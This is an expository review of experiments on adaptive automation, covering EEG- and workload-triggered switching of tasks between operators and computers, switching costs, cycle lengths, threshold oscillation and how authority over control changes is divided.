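Freeman also found a small improvement in tracking. Among the 18 people whose performance data were not lost to technical problems, the average error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback. The improvement did not differ significantly between the three indices, although two of them had failed the switching test, so something other than well-timed switching may have improved tracking. But with six people per index, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

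One possible explanation is the length of the manual periods. Frequent switching shortens them, and the computer presumably leaves the target near the centre of the screen at each handover. People would then have less time to drift off target, regardless of their brain activity. The comparison between the two rules also lacks a neutral baseline. Positive feedback deliberately drives people towards extremes, so negative feedback might look good only because positive feedback is harmful.

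These early systems responded to whether the index was rising or falling, not to its level. As Prinzel and colleagues point out, such a rule can automate a task for someone who is barely engaged, just because the latest reading is slightly higher than the one before. Freeman's group therefore switched to comparing the index with each person's baseline. In two experiments published in 1999, tracking was better under negative feedback with either rule, and performance was better with the baseline rule than with the rising-or-falling rule. In *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) reported three more tracking experiments, one of which compared electrodes over the frontal, parietal and temporal parts of the head.

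### Giving one person's schedule to another

An experimenter can test whether the timing of the switches matters by using yoked controls, who receive the switches that another participant's brain activity triggered. If the controls perform as well as the participants whose own brain activity triggered the switches, a timer could trigger them instead.

Prinzel and colleagues ran this comparison with 36 students in three groups of 12. In the adaptive group, each person's EEG determined when the tracking task switched between automatic and manual control. The yoked group received those schedules, and a third group received about as many switches at random times. Everyone also counted the rare high tones in a series played through headphones. Each person did one 16-minute trial under each feedback rule or the schedule that replaced it. In the adaptive group, control changed about 69 times under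 negative feedback and 51 times under positive feedback, or roughly every 14 and 19 seconds.

The adaptive group had an average tracking error of 8.6 over both trials, compared with 11.1 in the yoked group and 10.5 in the random group. Its members rated their workload at 64 on a 100-point scale, while the other groups rated theirs at about 88. The advantage came mostly from the negative-feedback trial, where the adaptive group tracked better and reported less workload than any group in any other condition. The yoked group had manual periods of the same length, so short bursts of tracking can't explain the difference.

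The tones provided a second, partly independent measure. About a third of a second after someone hears a rare sound they are listening for, the EEG shows a bump called the P300, which tends to shrink when another task uses up their attention. Under negative feedback, the P300 was about twice as large in the adaptive group as in the other two groups. This suggests that the adaptive group had more attention to spare, and it is stronger evidence than the engagement index, which the system was using to make its decisions.

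The result is the best evidence that timing switches by EEG can help with a manual task, but how the feedback loop achieved this is less clear. An effective regulator should keep engagement close to the baseline. Under negative feedback, however, the index averaged about 8 while people tracked and between 11 and 12 while the computer did. Under positive feedback the averages were about 12 and 8, so the gap between the two modes was similar under both kinds of feedback. Freeman had found a similar pattern in the beta and theta bands. The system changed control more often under negative feedback but did not clearly hold engagement much steadier.

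Comparison with the yoked and random groups rules out the amount of switching as an explanation, but those groups may have received the tracking task at particularly bad moments, which would make them easier to outperform. None of the three groups had a regular schedule, which would let people prepare and might have closed some of the gap. *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2003) appears to be the journal version of this experiment, so it should not count as a second success.

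According to Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), a 1997 experiment by the same group found that adaptive allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high. At levels in between, it made performance worse.

### A test that included missed failures

The experiments so far measured how well people tracked a target by hand, not how well they supervised a computer. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues added the monitoring task used in the earliest complacency research. Students managed fuel and tracked a target while backing up an automated system that monitored four gauges and missed either 10% or 35% of the faults. This system stayed on throughout, and only the tracking task switched between automatic and manual control. The experiment therefore tested whether regulating engagement through one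 task would help people catch failures in another.

In the first experiment, the EEG of half the participants controlled the tracking task under negative feedback, and the other half were yoked to them. Each participant completed a 20-minute practice session, which provided their baseline, and then three 15-minute trials. At the end of each trial, the screen went blank and participants reported the values of five displays from memory, as a measure of situation awareness. Bailey and colleagues excluded four of the 40 students because they could not do the tasks adequately.

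How automation was invoked had no significant effect on tracking, fuel management, detection of failures or reported workload. Students in the adaptive group detected 87% of the automation failures, and yoked students detected 77%. If the published standard deviations describe individual students, that ten-point difference is uncertain by about 17 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit, or with one as large as the 27 points reported for a single ten-minute return to manual control. There was also much less complacency to correct than in the early experiments.

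Bailey and colleagues did find that recall differed with complacency potential, a person's general readiness to rely on automation. They measured it with a questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automated devices and split the students at the median. High scorers recalled about 55% of the display values, and low scorers recalled 73%. The difference was much smaller in the adaptive group than in the yoked group, which Bailey and colleagues took as a sign that the brain-based system helps people prone to complacency.

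That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In the follow-up tests, yoked students with high complacency potential did worse than low-scoring students in either group. But the tests did not show a significant difference between high-scoring students with and without the adaptive system, which is the comparison that would support the conclusion. Each of those subgroups had only about nine people. Remembering a display's value is also different from noticing that the computer has missed a fault, and the adaptive system had no significant effect on noticing missed faults.

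In the second experiment, another 40 students worked without EEG equipment, and Bailey and colleagues again excluded four. Half could press the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds, and the others were yoked to them. The students who controlled the automation had an average fuel management error about 43% larger than their yoked partners and rated their workload at 73, compared with 61. Most of them automated tracking only about 7% of the time. Those who pressed the space bar most also tracked worst, although this may be because students who were struggling asked for more help.

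Bailey and colleagues then compared the students whose EEG had controlled the tracking task with those who had used the button. The groups differed significantly only in reported workload, which was 59 with EEG control and 73 with the button. The EEG group detected 87% of failures and the button group 89%. The groups came from separate experiments and spent different amounts of time under automation, so the workload difference can't be attributed to the use of brain activity alone. It also doesn't show that EEG control reduced workload, because workload ratings in the first experiment did not differ significantly between the adaptive and yoked students.

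Bailey and colleagues differ from Prinzel and colleagues on whether a person's own EEG produces better-timed switches than someone else's. Prinzel's participants had little to do besides the tracking task and counting tones, so taking tracking away freed most of their attention. Bailey's participants still had fuel and gauges to deal with. That may explain the difference, but so could chance, because the groups had only 12 and 18 people.

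### Help when workload is high

Later systems replaced the single formula with a classifier, a program that learns from examples which patterns in a person's signals go with which state. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), Wilson and Russell fed operators' bodily signals into an artificial neural network, which learned to distinguish high from low workload in real time during a simulated uncrewed aircraft task. They also set individually for each operator the difficulty at which the aid would start, since the same mission can overwhelm one person and be manageable for another. The aid improved performance significantly. This is evidence that bodily signals can be used to relieve overload in a more complicated task than tracking, but not that they help anyone notice a failing aid.

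Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, applied a similar method to air traffic control. They recruited 12 students who were finishing three years of controller training in Toulouse. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while nine electrodes recorded EEG. The classifier compared the two recordings' theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back, and gave each useful feature a weight. During the real test, the software added up the weighted features, averaged the result over 30 seconds and switched the help on whenever the average exceeded the student's own threshold.

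The help changed the radar screen and did not take over any decisions. It hid noncritical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was calling, and made collision alerts more noticeable. Each student worked two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive help available and one without. Both scenarios began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones.

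On the calibration recordings, the classifier was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its usefulness depends on how often overload occurs. If an operator is overloaded 20% of the time and the classifier is equally accurate in both states, it would correctly detect overload during 15% of the shift and wrongly report it during another 20%, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Averaging over 30 seconds should improve these results. However, the software analysed two-second segments that each started an eighth of a second after the last, so neighbouring segments were nearly identical. If some of them were in the training data and their neighbours were in the test data, the 75% figure is too high.

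In the test, the help came on more often during hard traffic than easy traffic, as intended. In the hard period, the EEG workload index was lower with help available than without it. Students also completed routine actions on the interface faster with help available, after an adjustment for the number of aircraft. They rated their own workload lower too, but this difference was not significant. Several of the significant results only just met the usual criterion, with *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05 and no reported correction for the number of tests.

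Aricò and colleagues showed that such a system can run in real time in a realistic simulator, but they did not show that the EEG was necessary. A less cluttered screen might have helped just as much if it had stayed on throughout the hard traffic or had been triggered by the number of aircraft. They also did not test whether students noticed when the software hid something it should have shown. That risk matters because the filter removes information when the controller has least time to look for it.

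### Returning work when vigilance falls

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, built a system for the opposite problem, and of the physiological systems described here, it comes closest to the original idea of returning a task to someone who has stopped paying attention. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers, with an average age of 45, supervised simulated arrivals and departures at Munich airport. The automation, of a kind that may become normal in future decades, handled nearly everything. The controllers had to step in only if aircraft risked coming too close together.

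Each controller worked through two 45-minute scenarios in random order. In one, automation stayed at its high level. In the other, software reviewed the controller's EEG every five minutes. If it had mostly indicated low vigilance, the automation dropped to a lower level, and if vigilance had recovered, the automation went back up. At the lower level, controllers had to:

- accept aircraft into their sector and give speed and altitude instructions themselves;
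- act on predicted conflicts and late aircraft, which the system highlighted but no longer resolved;
- watch a larger sector and answer questions about the traffic.

The researchers used an eye tracker alongside the EEG, but it did not affect the level of automation. At the lower level, it triggered a highlight around any aircraft that the controller had not looked at for as long as the aircraft took to fly 1.5 nautical miles. They also used it to measure where people looked.

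The vigilance score, which ran from about 0 to 1, averaged 0.42 with fixed automation and 0.51 with adaptive automation. The system classed vigilance as low 60% of the time with fixed automation and 39% of the time with adaptive automation. Between the first and last five minutes, the score dropped by 50% with fixed automation and by 21% with adaptive automation. Controllers also looked at new aircraft significantly sooner with adaptive automation, with averages of roughly four to five seconds in both scenarios. Reported workload was slightly higher with adaptive automation (43 versus 38), as one would expect when people get work back, but the difference was not significant.

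The main weakness is that Di Flumeri and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the classifier, and its training leaves some doubt about what it learned. Each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes beforehand. The researchers labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low vigilance, and asked two early questions to make the start more engaging. They did not check that every controller had become less vigilant. The classifier could partly be detecting elapsed time, since electrodes and skin also change slowly during a recording. Manual work with a mouse could also change the EEG, even if the person were no better at spotting trouble.

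The eye-tracking results could help check the score, but they are mixed. Controllers' first looks were faster with adaptive automation, which is encouraging, though the highlighting may have contributed. It could have shortened only the longest delays, because an aircraft flying at 250 knots takes about 22 seconds to cover 1.5 nautical miles. Di Flumeri and colleagues had also planned to treat more fixations per second as a sign of vigilance. When controllers made slightly fewer with adaptive automation (4.3 against 4.6), the researchers interpreted this as more careful looking. That may be correct, but the result is weak evidence for the system because they would have counted either an increase or a decrease as support.

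The researchers had no performance measure because highly automated control left the controllers doing almost nothing that could be scored. They could have made the automation fail a few times and counted how many failures the controllers caught. They also compared whole scenarios, so the results don't show whether vigilance stayed higher after the level of automation rose again, which is the carry-over benefit that would justify the extra work.

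Di Flumeri and colleagues suggest adding a scenario in which automation changes at random times. The lower level combined manual control, highlighting, questions and a bigger sector, and any of these might keep someone awake without measuring their brain activity. The study makes it plausible that a system can detect when professionals are flagging and give them something to do, but it leaves open whether changing the automation on a fixed schedule would work equally well.

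### Calibration, movement and ambiguous signals

All of these systems need a recording of the individual before they can start, and the choice of recording affects every later decision. Prinzel and colleagues recorded the baseline while people sat quietly, whereas Bailey and colleagues recorded it while people practised the tasks. The same reading could count as high engagement against the resting baseline and low against the practice baseline. The classifiers need examples of both states, which is difficult for vigilance because the operator has to become bored before the second state can be recorded. Di Flumeri and colleagues spent 15 minutes on calibration for 90 minutes of work.

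They also calibrated on the same day as the test, as did the other researchers described above. Their results therefore provide no evidence about drift between days, which could arise from slight differences in electrode placement or from how well people slept. In the invented example, if the baseline of 8 came from yesterday and the same state of mind gave a reading of 7 today, the system would treat an ordinary level of engagement as a lapse and keep returning the task. Recalibrating before each shift would reduce the problem but add daily work.

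Movement can look like brain activity in the recording. A blink produces a large, slow voltage that overlaps with theta, so Aricò and colleagues and Di Flumeri and colleagues used an electrode on the forehead to estimate and subtract blinks. Their software also discarded any piece of the recording with voltages beyond 100 microvolts or an abrupt jump between neighbouring samples. In the seated laboratory task, Bailey and colleagues could expect to lose less than 1% of the data this way. But controllers talk, turn and reach for things, probably most when they are busy. Data would then be missing from the periods that a workload trigger is supposed to detect, and the designer has to decide whether control should change when there is a gap.

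Even a clean signal can be hard to interpret, because theta can rise both when people work harder and when they get drowsy. In the engagement index, more theta means less engagement, so the system gives the person more to do. In the classifier that Aricò and colleagues trained, more theta at the front of the head usually means higher workload, so the system gives help. Alpha helps distinguish effort from drowsiness, because it tends to fall with difficulty and rise with drowsiness, and the location of the electrodes also matters. But a classifier trained only on easy and hard traffic has no category for a controller who is falling asleep.

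These signals also don't show what a person is engaged with, which matters for complacency. The busy people who missed gauge failures in the 1993 experiment would probably have had a high engagement index, so negative feedback, like a workload model, would not have returned the gauge task to them. An eye tracker suits this problem better because it can at least detect that nobody has looked at the gauges for a minute. Di Flumeri and colleagues used one in roughly this way to highlight neglected aircraft.

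Comfort has long been an obstacle. A page for a 1995 workshop, *Developments in Neural Human-System Interface Design*, listed individual differences, unstable measures, noise and "habitability" as formidable problems, and described dry electrodes as promising but controversial. In 2001, Prinzel and colleagues were still cleaning each scalp with alcohol, injecting conductive gel and lightly scraping the skin with a blunt needle. In 2019, Di Flumeri and colleagues used 15 conventional electrodes wired to an amplifier, though they expected newer, less intrusive devices to make such systems more practical.

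These practical limits may explain why Johnson ranks triggers based on the operator's state highly, while Vogl and colleagues have doubts about noisy signals. A method can work well in a one-hour experiment, with a technician present and equipment calibrated that morning, but still be a poor choice for a cockpit.

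## The costs of switching and the choice of cycle length

A trigger that responds within seconds can switch a task back and forth within seconds. In Prinzel and colleagues' EEG experiment, control of the tracking task changed about every 14 seconds under negative feedback. The single-return experiment, by contrast, had one ten-minute manual period in an hour and a half. Cycle time, the length of the alternating automated and manual periods, varies widely between schemes, and each change of control may burden the operator. This burden takes several forms, and a measure that captures one can easily miss another.

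| Cost | How to measure it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to regain the task's state | Seconds from the transfer until performance is steady | Averaging over a long period |
| Errors just after transfer | Errors in a short window after the transfer, compared with uninterrupted manual work | Practice, or a computer that hands the task over in good order |
| Disruption of other tasks | Performance on the other tasks in the same window | Too few events in the window |
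| Uncertainty about who has control | Questions about which tasks are automated, or key presses for a task the computer is doing | Questions that come long after the change |
| Extra workload | Ratings or bodily signals around the transfer | A single rating for the whole session |

Extra errors after a transfer suggest a return-to-manual deficit, meaning that a person performs worse by hand just after automation ends than they would have if they had never had it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person at the same moment, so an experiment needs a comparison group that never had automation.

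### Ten-minute periods in the 1991 Navy study

Parasuraman and colleagues looked for such a deficit in a 1991 study for the Navy. Twenty-four people without pilot training did the tracking, gauge and fuel tasks in four 30-minute sessions over two days. They did all three tasks by hand for the first and last ten minutes of each session. During the middle ten minutes, six people had tracking automated, six had the gauges automated and six had fuel management automated. The other six spent that time on an unrelated reaction-time task.

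| Measure | Manual period before automation | Manual period after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a gauge fault | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Gauge faults detected | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel error | 464 gallons | 443 gallons |

None of these differences was significant, and only the detection of gauge faults got worse. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that returning to manual control did not impair performance.

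The design could easily have missed a deficit. The second manual period always came after the first, and people were still improving with practice, which could have offset a deficit. The six people with the reaction-time task were meant to separate the two effects, but the researchers decided they didn't need the comparison because they had found no deficit. That reasoning only works if practice had no effect. If tracking error fell by 12% in the group without automation and by 3.5% in each of the other three, the average improvement would be the reported 5.6%, even though automation had removed most of the gain from practice. These group figures are invented, but the published averages are compatible with them.

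Averaging over ten minutes would also hide a short deficit. If tracking error doubled for the first 15 seconds after a return, the ten-minute average would rise by only 2.5%. The gauge task was even less likely to show a brief deficit, because faults came 90 to 320 seconds apart and few, if any, could have occurred in the first minute. The study provides reasonable evidence against a large deficit lasting several minutes, but little evidence about the moments just after a transfer.

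The study also measured what people gained from automation. While the computer did one task, people's tracking error was 16% lower than in the manual period before it, and they responded to gauge faults 19% faster. They still paid some attention to the automated task, reporting about 40% of the small irregularities that the experimenters had asked them to count. But the gains were reliable only in the first session. With practice, people got better at doing all three tasks by hand but improved little in the periods with automation. By the third session they were detecting nearly all the gauge faults, which left automation little room to improve detection. Response times could still have improved, though, and Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people might also need training in working with automation.

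An experiment with novices may therefore overstate how much each switch would relieve a trained operator. If the benefits of switching shrink with experience but the drawbacks don't, a schedule that suits a novice could switch too often for a trained operator.

### Returning after two hours

The Navy study left open whether longer periods of automation would cause a deficit. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested a much longer period with 56 engineering students, who looked after a simulated life-support system. Everyone diagnosed and managed faults by hand for 40 minutes. Three groups then had an automated aid for three more 40-minute blocks, while a fourth continued by hand. Everyone then worked by hand in a final block.

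All three aids diagnosed faults. One did only that, another also recommended actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student had agreed. When they returned to manual work, students in all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Students who had continued to carry out the actions themselves were considerably better at keeping oxygen within its limits during a fault in the last block than in the first, whereas those whose aid had carried out the actions were slightly worse. This last group also reported the largest rise in workload when the aid was withdrawn.

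This is what one would expect if people lose, or fail to develop, the particular skill needed for the work the computer does for them. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is fairly weak. The difference appeared on one of three measures, and they tested it after pooling the two groups with less automated aids. They also mention an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which people performed better on returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, though practice and differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret. Still, the comparison shows that a before-and-after test isn't enough, because a slight decline can look unimportant unless one knows how much other people improved over the same period.

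### Cycles of 15, 30 and 60 seconds

At the other extreme, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, switched a tracking task between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They thought such short periods were realistic for combat aircraft, where a pilot may hand over other tasks for the half minute spent over a target. Six experienced pilots each completed nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of cycle time and tracking difficulty, and always did the fuel and monitoring tasks by hand. Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994), in *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, aimed at finding the shortest acceptable cycle.

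The pilots tracked best with 15-second cycles and significantly worse with 60-second cycles, the opposite of what Scallen and colleagues had expected. Cycle time had no significant effect on the other two tasks. The researchers called the tracking result counter-intuitive, but still concluded that their results supported the view that excessively short cycles disrupt performance.

Their tracking results do not support that conclusion. They separately analyzed the first 15 seconds after each automated period and found that cycle time made no difference to tracking. Those 15 seconds are the entire manual period with 15-second cycles, but only the first quarter of it with 60-second cycles. If tracking was equally good in the first 15 seconds under every schedule but worse on average with longer cycles, it must have deteriorated later in the longer manual periods.

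An invented example reproduces the whole pattern without any effect of switching on the pilot. Suppose tracking error is always 60 units in the first 15 seconds after a handover and 80 units after that. The average over the manual period is then:

- 60 with 15-second cycles;
- 70 with 30-second cycles;
- 75 with 60-second cycles.

Error could be low at first because the computer had been keeping the cursor near the target. The pilot would take over with almost no error, then drift away from the target over the next few seconds. Scallen and colleagues describe a progressive loss of capability during manual control, but pilots with an average of 3,700 flying hours seem unlikely to lose much capability within a minute. Every trial included switching, so the experiment can't show whether tracking was better or worse than it would have been under uninterrupted manual control.

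The evidence for disruption comes from the pilots' own reports. Most of the five who completed the final questionnaire agreed that automating the tracking reduced their workload, but they found the changes moderately distracting. Three said they couldn't track to the best of their ability immediately after taking over. Ratings of time pressure and mental effort were also higher with 15-second cycles, though the differences fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06 and 0.08).

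The timing of these ratings may have contributed to the difference. The pilots gave them 15 seconds before the end of each five-minute trial. If the cycles ran on schedule, control changed at that moment in the 15-second condition, while the other two conditions were partway through a period. Pilots in the 15-second condition may therefore have been rating the effort of a changeover rather than of the whole schedule. That would still be evidence that switching takes extra effort, but only momentarily.

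The only hint of disruption to another task was that pilots managed fuel somewhat worse in the first 15 seconds after a return to manual control when the tracking was harder. This difference did not appear over whole trials. It was also marginal (*p* = 0.059) and related to tracking difficulty, not cycle time. Too few gauge and light faults occurred in those 15 seconds to analyse. With only six pilots, the experiment could have missed substantial effects on either task.

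### Share of time and frequency of switching

Scallen and colleagues always gave the computer half of the tracking time and varied only how often control changed. Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied the computer's share instead. A dissertation abstract, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty people ran a simulated control task while monitoring a gauge. The computer helped with the control task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. The experiment also included conditions with automation throughout and with no automation.

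The computer helped at five levels. At the lowest, called batch processing, people made the decisions and the computer carried them out. At the highest, the computer did everything. The level of help affected performance on the control task and situation awareness much more than the share of time the computer helped. The share of time mattered more for reported workload and for gauge monitoring, which improved when the computer helped for longer. But people monitored the gauge by hand, so this is evidence that the help relieved them of other work, not that they supervised the computer better.

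The level of automation and the share of time it was used also interacted. Batch processing was the best level overall and 100% was the best share, but combining them did not give the best performance. A designer therefore can't identify the best level and the best share in separate experiments and simply combine them. Johnson cites Kaber and Endsley as showing that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. This overstates the benefit of adaptive automation, since the share of time had little effect on performance or situation awareness.

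The dissertation calls the share of time "cycle time", which is easy to confuse with the length of a cycle. If the computer works for *A* minutes and the person for *M* minutes in each cycle, the computer's share is *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*), and control changes 120 ÷ (*A* + *M*) times an hour. So two schedules with the same share can differ tenfold in how often they interrupt the operator.

The last column of the table below also assumes that recovery takes 40 seconds. Schwarz, writing about cars that hand control back to their drivers, cites data suggesting that a driver may need about 15 seconds to regain control after highly automated driving, and as long as 40 seconds to stabilize the car fully. The longer figure is probably too pessimistic for someone who has been watching a simple tracking display and holding the joystick.

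| Automated period | Manual period | Computer's share | Changes per hour | Manual time spent recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 50% | 240 | All of it |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 50% | 60 | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% | 6 | 7% |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 80% | 24 | 67% |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% | 2.4 | 7% |

If recovery always takes the same time, the proportion of a manual period lost to it depends only on the length of that period. Someone who needs 40 seconds to recover would spend most of a one-minute manual period doing so, whether the computer had been in control for one minute or four. In practice, recovery may take longer after a longer automated period, because more will have changed.

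### Losing track of who has control

An operator who recovers quickly after a switch can still be unsure which tasks are theirs. Students in Montgomery's study pressed gauge keys by mistake more often when the computer returned the gauges automatically than when the students took them back themselves. These mistaken key presses are a useful measure because they show confusion as it happens.

In their study of adaptive automation with Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues measured it by freezing the simulation at intervals and asking the aviators about the state of the tasks. Some questions tested comprehension, including one about which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. In half the sessions, the system changed control by itself. In the other half, it suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. The researchers also varied whether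 a panel explained the system's workload estimates.

| Score | System switches, no panel | Aviator switches, no panel | System switches, panel | Aviator switches, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Communications task (%) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |

Comprehension was clearly worse when the system made the changes. This may be partly because people who have just pressed a switch can remember doing so. Perception, which the researchers tested with questions about what was on the display, was slightly better when the system made the changes. The aviators therefore lost track of the division of work more than of the instruments.

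Performance on the communications task was also worse when the system made the changes. A change of control in the middle of a radio message could disrupt performance. But aviators who controlled the switches could leave the radio to the computer, which scored about 80%, so their higher scores may be partly due to the computer. Ratings of overall workload after each session hardly differed between the two arrangements.

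Without a static session for comparison, these figures can't show how much the switching itself reduced comprehension. The explanatory panel didn't solve the problem, since comprehension scores were lowest in sessions that combined the panel with system-controlled changes.

### How a system starts to oscillate

Switching costs matter most when each switch triggers another. Scallen and colleagues describe how this can happen when a system automates a task because the operator is overloaded, then returns it once workload falls. Taking the task back raises workload again, which triggers more automation. They feared that this oscillation could badly damage performance or annoy pilots so much that they would turn the system off.

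A numerical example shows when this happens. Suppose a system checks an operator's workload every ten seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that:

- the operator's other work contributes 50 points;
- tracking by hand adds 25 points, while supervising the computer's tracking adds 5;
- taking the tracking back adds another 10 points for the first 30 seconds.

With a single workload threshold of 65, the system automates tracking when workload is above 65 and returns it to the operator when workload is below. An operator tracking by hand has a workload of 75, so the computer takes over. Workload falls to 55, so the operator gets the task back, and workload jumps to 85. Control changes at every check, or 360 times an hour, even though the operator's other work has not changed.

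The usual remedy is to automate the task when workload rises above one threshold and return it only when workload falls below a second, lower threshold. Vogl and colleagues' system had separate thresholds like these. But two thresholds stop the oscillation only if they are far enough apart. With thresholds of 70 and 60, the operator's workload of 75 still triggers automation, and the resulting workload of 55 still triggers a return. With thresholds of 70 and 50, a workload of 55 is not low enough to trigger a return, so the computer keeps the task.

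Now suppose the other work falls to 44 points. Workload under automation drops to 49, and the system returns the tracking task to the operator. Tracking by hand would eventually bring workload to 69, just within the limit, but taking over adds 10 points temporarily, raising it to 79. At the next check, the system automates the task again, and the oscillation resumes. A minimum period of two minutes in each mode would prevent this, because the extra 10 points would be gone by the time the system could change control again.

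| Rule | Other work at 50 points | Other work falls to 44 points |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 65 | Control changes at every check | Control changes at every check |
| Limits of 70 and 60 | Control changes at every check | Control changes at every check |
| Limits of 70 and 50 | Computer keeps the task | Control changes at every check |
| Limits of 70 and 50, with a two-minute minimum | Computer keeps the task | Operator takes it back and keeps it |

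More generally, the gap between the limits has to be at least as large as the change in workload that the switch itself causes. Let *U* and *L* be the upper and lower limits, *m* and *a* the workload of doing the task by hand and of supervising it, and *h* the temporary cost of taking it back. A switch cannot immediately trigger its own reversal if

*U* − *L* ≥ (*m* − *a*) + *h*.

In the example, the gap would have to be 30 points. Limits of 70 and 40 would work without a minimum period, but the operator would not get the task back until the other work fell below 35 points. A minimum period allows a narrower gap because *h* fades before control can change again. It also limits switching when the other work really rises and falls quickly. With a two-minute minimum, control can change at most 30 times an hour.

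Scallen and colleagues proposed a minimum period of this kind, which they called a moratorium. It would apply to each task separately, so the system could still switch other tasks in the meantime. The drawback is that an operator who suddenly becomes overloaded may have to wait for help. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the computer take over at once in an emergency and enforcing the minimum only before returning the task to the operator. The operator would then get less practice at the task during busy periods.

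Smaller changes are another possible remedy. De Greef and Arciszewski's naval system would move a few tracks at a time instead of a whole task, so *m* − *a* would be small. But partial changes can have their own problems. In one of the experiments in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, people made about 114% more errors when heart rate triggered a partial change than with the other combinations, which included heart rate triggering a complete change. The dissertation's second experiment recorded the level of automation over time to see whether it stabilised. This is a sensible test for any adaptive system, because average performance alone would not show how often control changed.

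### Ending automation by the clock or by workload

A designer can also use a threshold to start automation and a timer to end it. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, compared this arrangement with one that uses a separate threshold to return the task to the operator. She simulated an operator who watches video from an uncrewed ground vehicle for threats while reporting changes on a map. The computer could take over the reporting. Fixed durations reduced workload more, but thresholds maintained situation awareness better.

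These results are predictions about a simulated person. Rusnock checked the workload model against ratings from 150 people, and its estimates correlated closely with the ratings (0.93), but those people had worked without adaptive automation. The model's estimates of how demanding the tasks are therefore have good support, but its predictions of what happens when tasks switch between the person and the automation have much less.

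In Rusnock's simulation, noticing, identifying and reporting a change on the map takes about three seconds. The system never takes over in the middle of that sequence, but waits until the operator is only scanning the map. The same rule would be useful in a real system, because a few seconds' delay does little harm and the operator isn't left unsure whether the computer has finished what they started.

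### Cycle length for relief and for re-engagement

Using two thresholds can stop oscillation but leave the automation static. In the example with limits of 70 and 50, the computer keeps the tracking task as long as the other work stays at 50 points. This is acceptable if the aim is to reduce workload, but it recreates the conditions in which people stop checking the automation. A scheme meant to prevent complacency also needs a maximum automated period, after which the operator gets the task back regardless of the workload estimate.

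Returning the task would raise the operator's workload to 75, above the upper limit, so the system would take the task away again as soon as the two-minute minimum had passed. To keep the operator involved for ten minutes, the designer would have to suspend the relief trigger for that time or lighten the other work first. Lightening the other work seems safer.

The two aims also call for different cycle lengths. Relief has to match the busy period, which may last less than a minute, and switching then takes up much of that time. Re-engagement allows longer cycles, because monitoring under static automation takes around 20 minutes to deteriorate noticeably, and the returns to manual control that seemed to improve it lasted ten minutes. With 40 minutes of automation between such returns, an operator who needed 40 seconds to recover each time would lose less than a minute an hour. That is a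 small loss compared with having a person spend ten minutes on a job that a good computer does better.

The average does not reflect the danger of something going wrong during those 40 seconds. A designer can reduce this danger by warning the operator beforehand and returning the task at a quiet moment. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, suggests avoiding handovers altogether by dividing a task between person and computer. He regards the drawbacks of handovers as a reason not to rely on cycling in the long term. In his simulator experiment with 12 pilots, a computer found and identified targets, then either fired by itself or left the firing to the pilot. Pilots responded faster to faults on a separate monitoring task when they kept control of the firing. Permanently keeping part of a task may therefore help people stay alert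 without repeated changes of control. To make sure that pilots kept watching the computer, Hancock had it choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, and after the fully automated trial he asked them how many targets it had destroyed correctly. With only one mistake per trial, this is a rough test of how well people notice such errors.

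## Who decides when control switches

After choosing a trigger and a cycle length, a designer must decide who has the final say over each change of control. Hilburn and colleagues, in Morrison's collection, describe a continuum of authority, from operators who ask for automation when they want it to systems that impose it. Most designs use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who starts the change | What happens if the operator does nothing |
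|---|---|---|
| Operator choice | The operator | Nothing changes |
| Consent | The system proposes it | Nothing changes |
| Veto | The system announces it | Control changes |
| Forced transfer | The system | Control changes, and the operator can't prevent it |

The difference between consent and veto matters a great deal for complacency, because an inattentive operator may not respond at all. If the operator overlooks a proposal to hand back the gauges, it lapses under a consent rule but goes ahead under a veto rule.

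Authority can also vary with the task. Hilburn and colleagues describe a 1985 scheme by Barnes and Grossman that separates functions over which the pilot keeps final authority from emergency functions that the system carries out without being asked. McDaniel wanted pilots to give informed consent at least for especially critical functions, such as launching weapons. Both proposals concern a computer taking over work, so a designer who adopted either would still have to decide who can return a task to the pilot.

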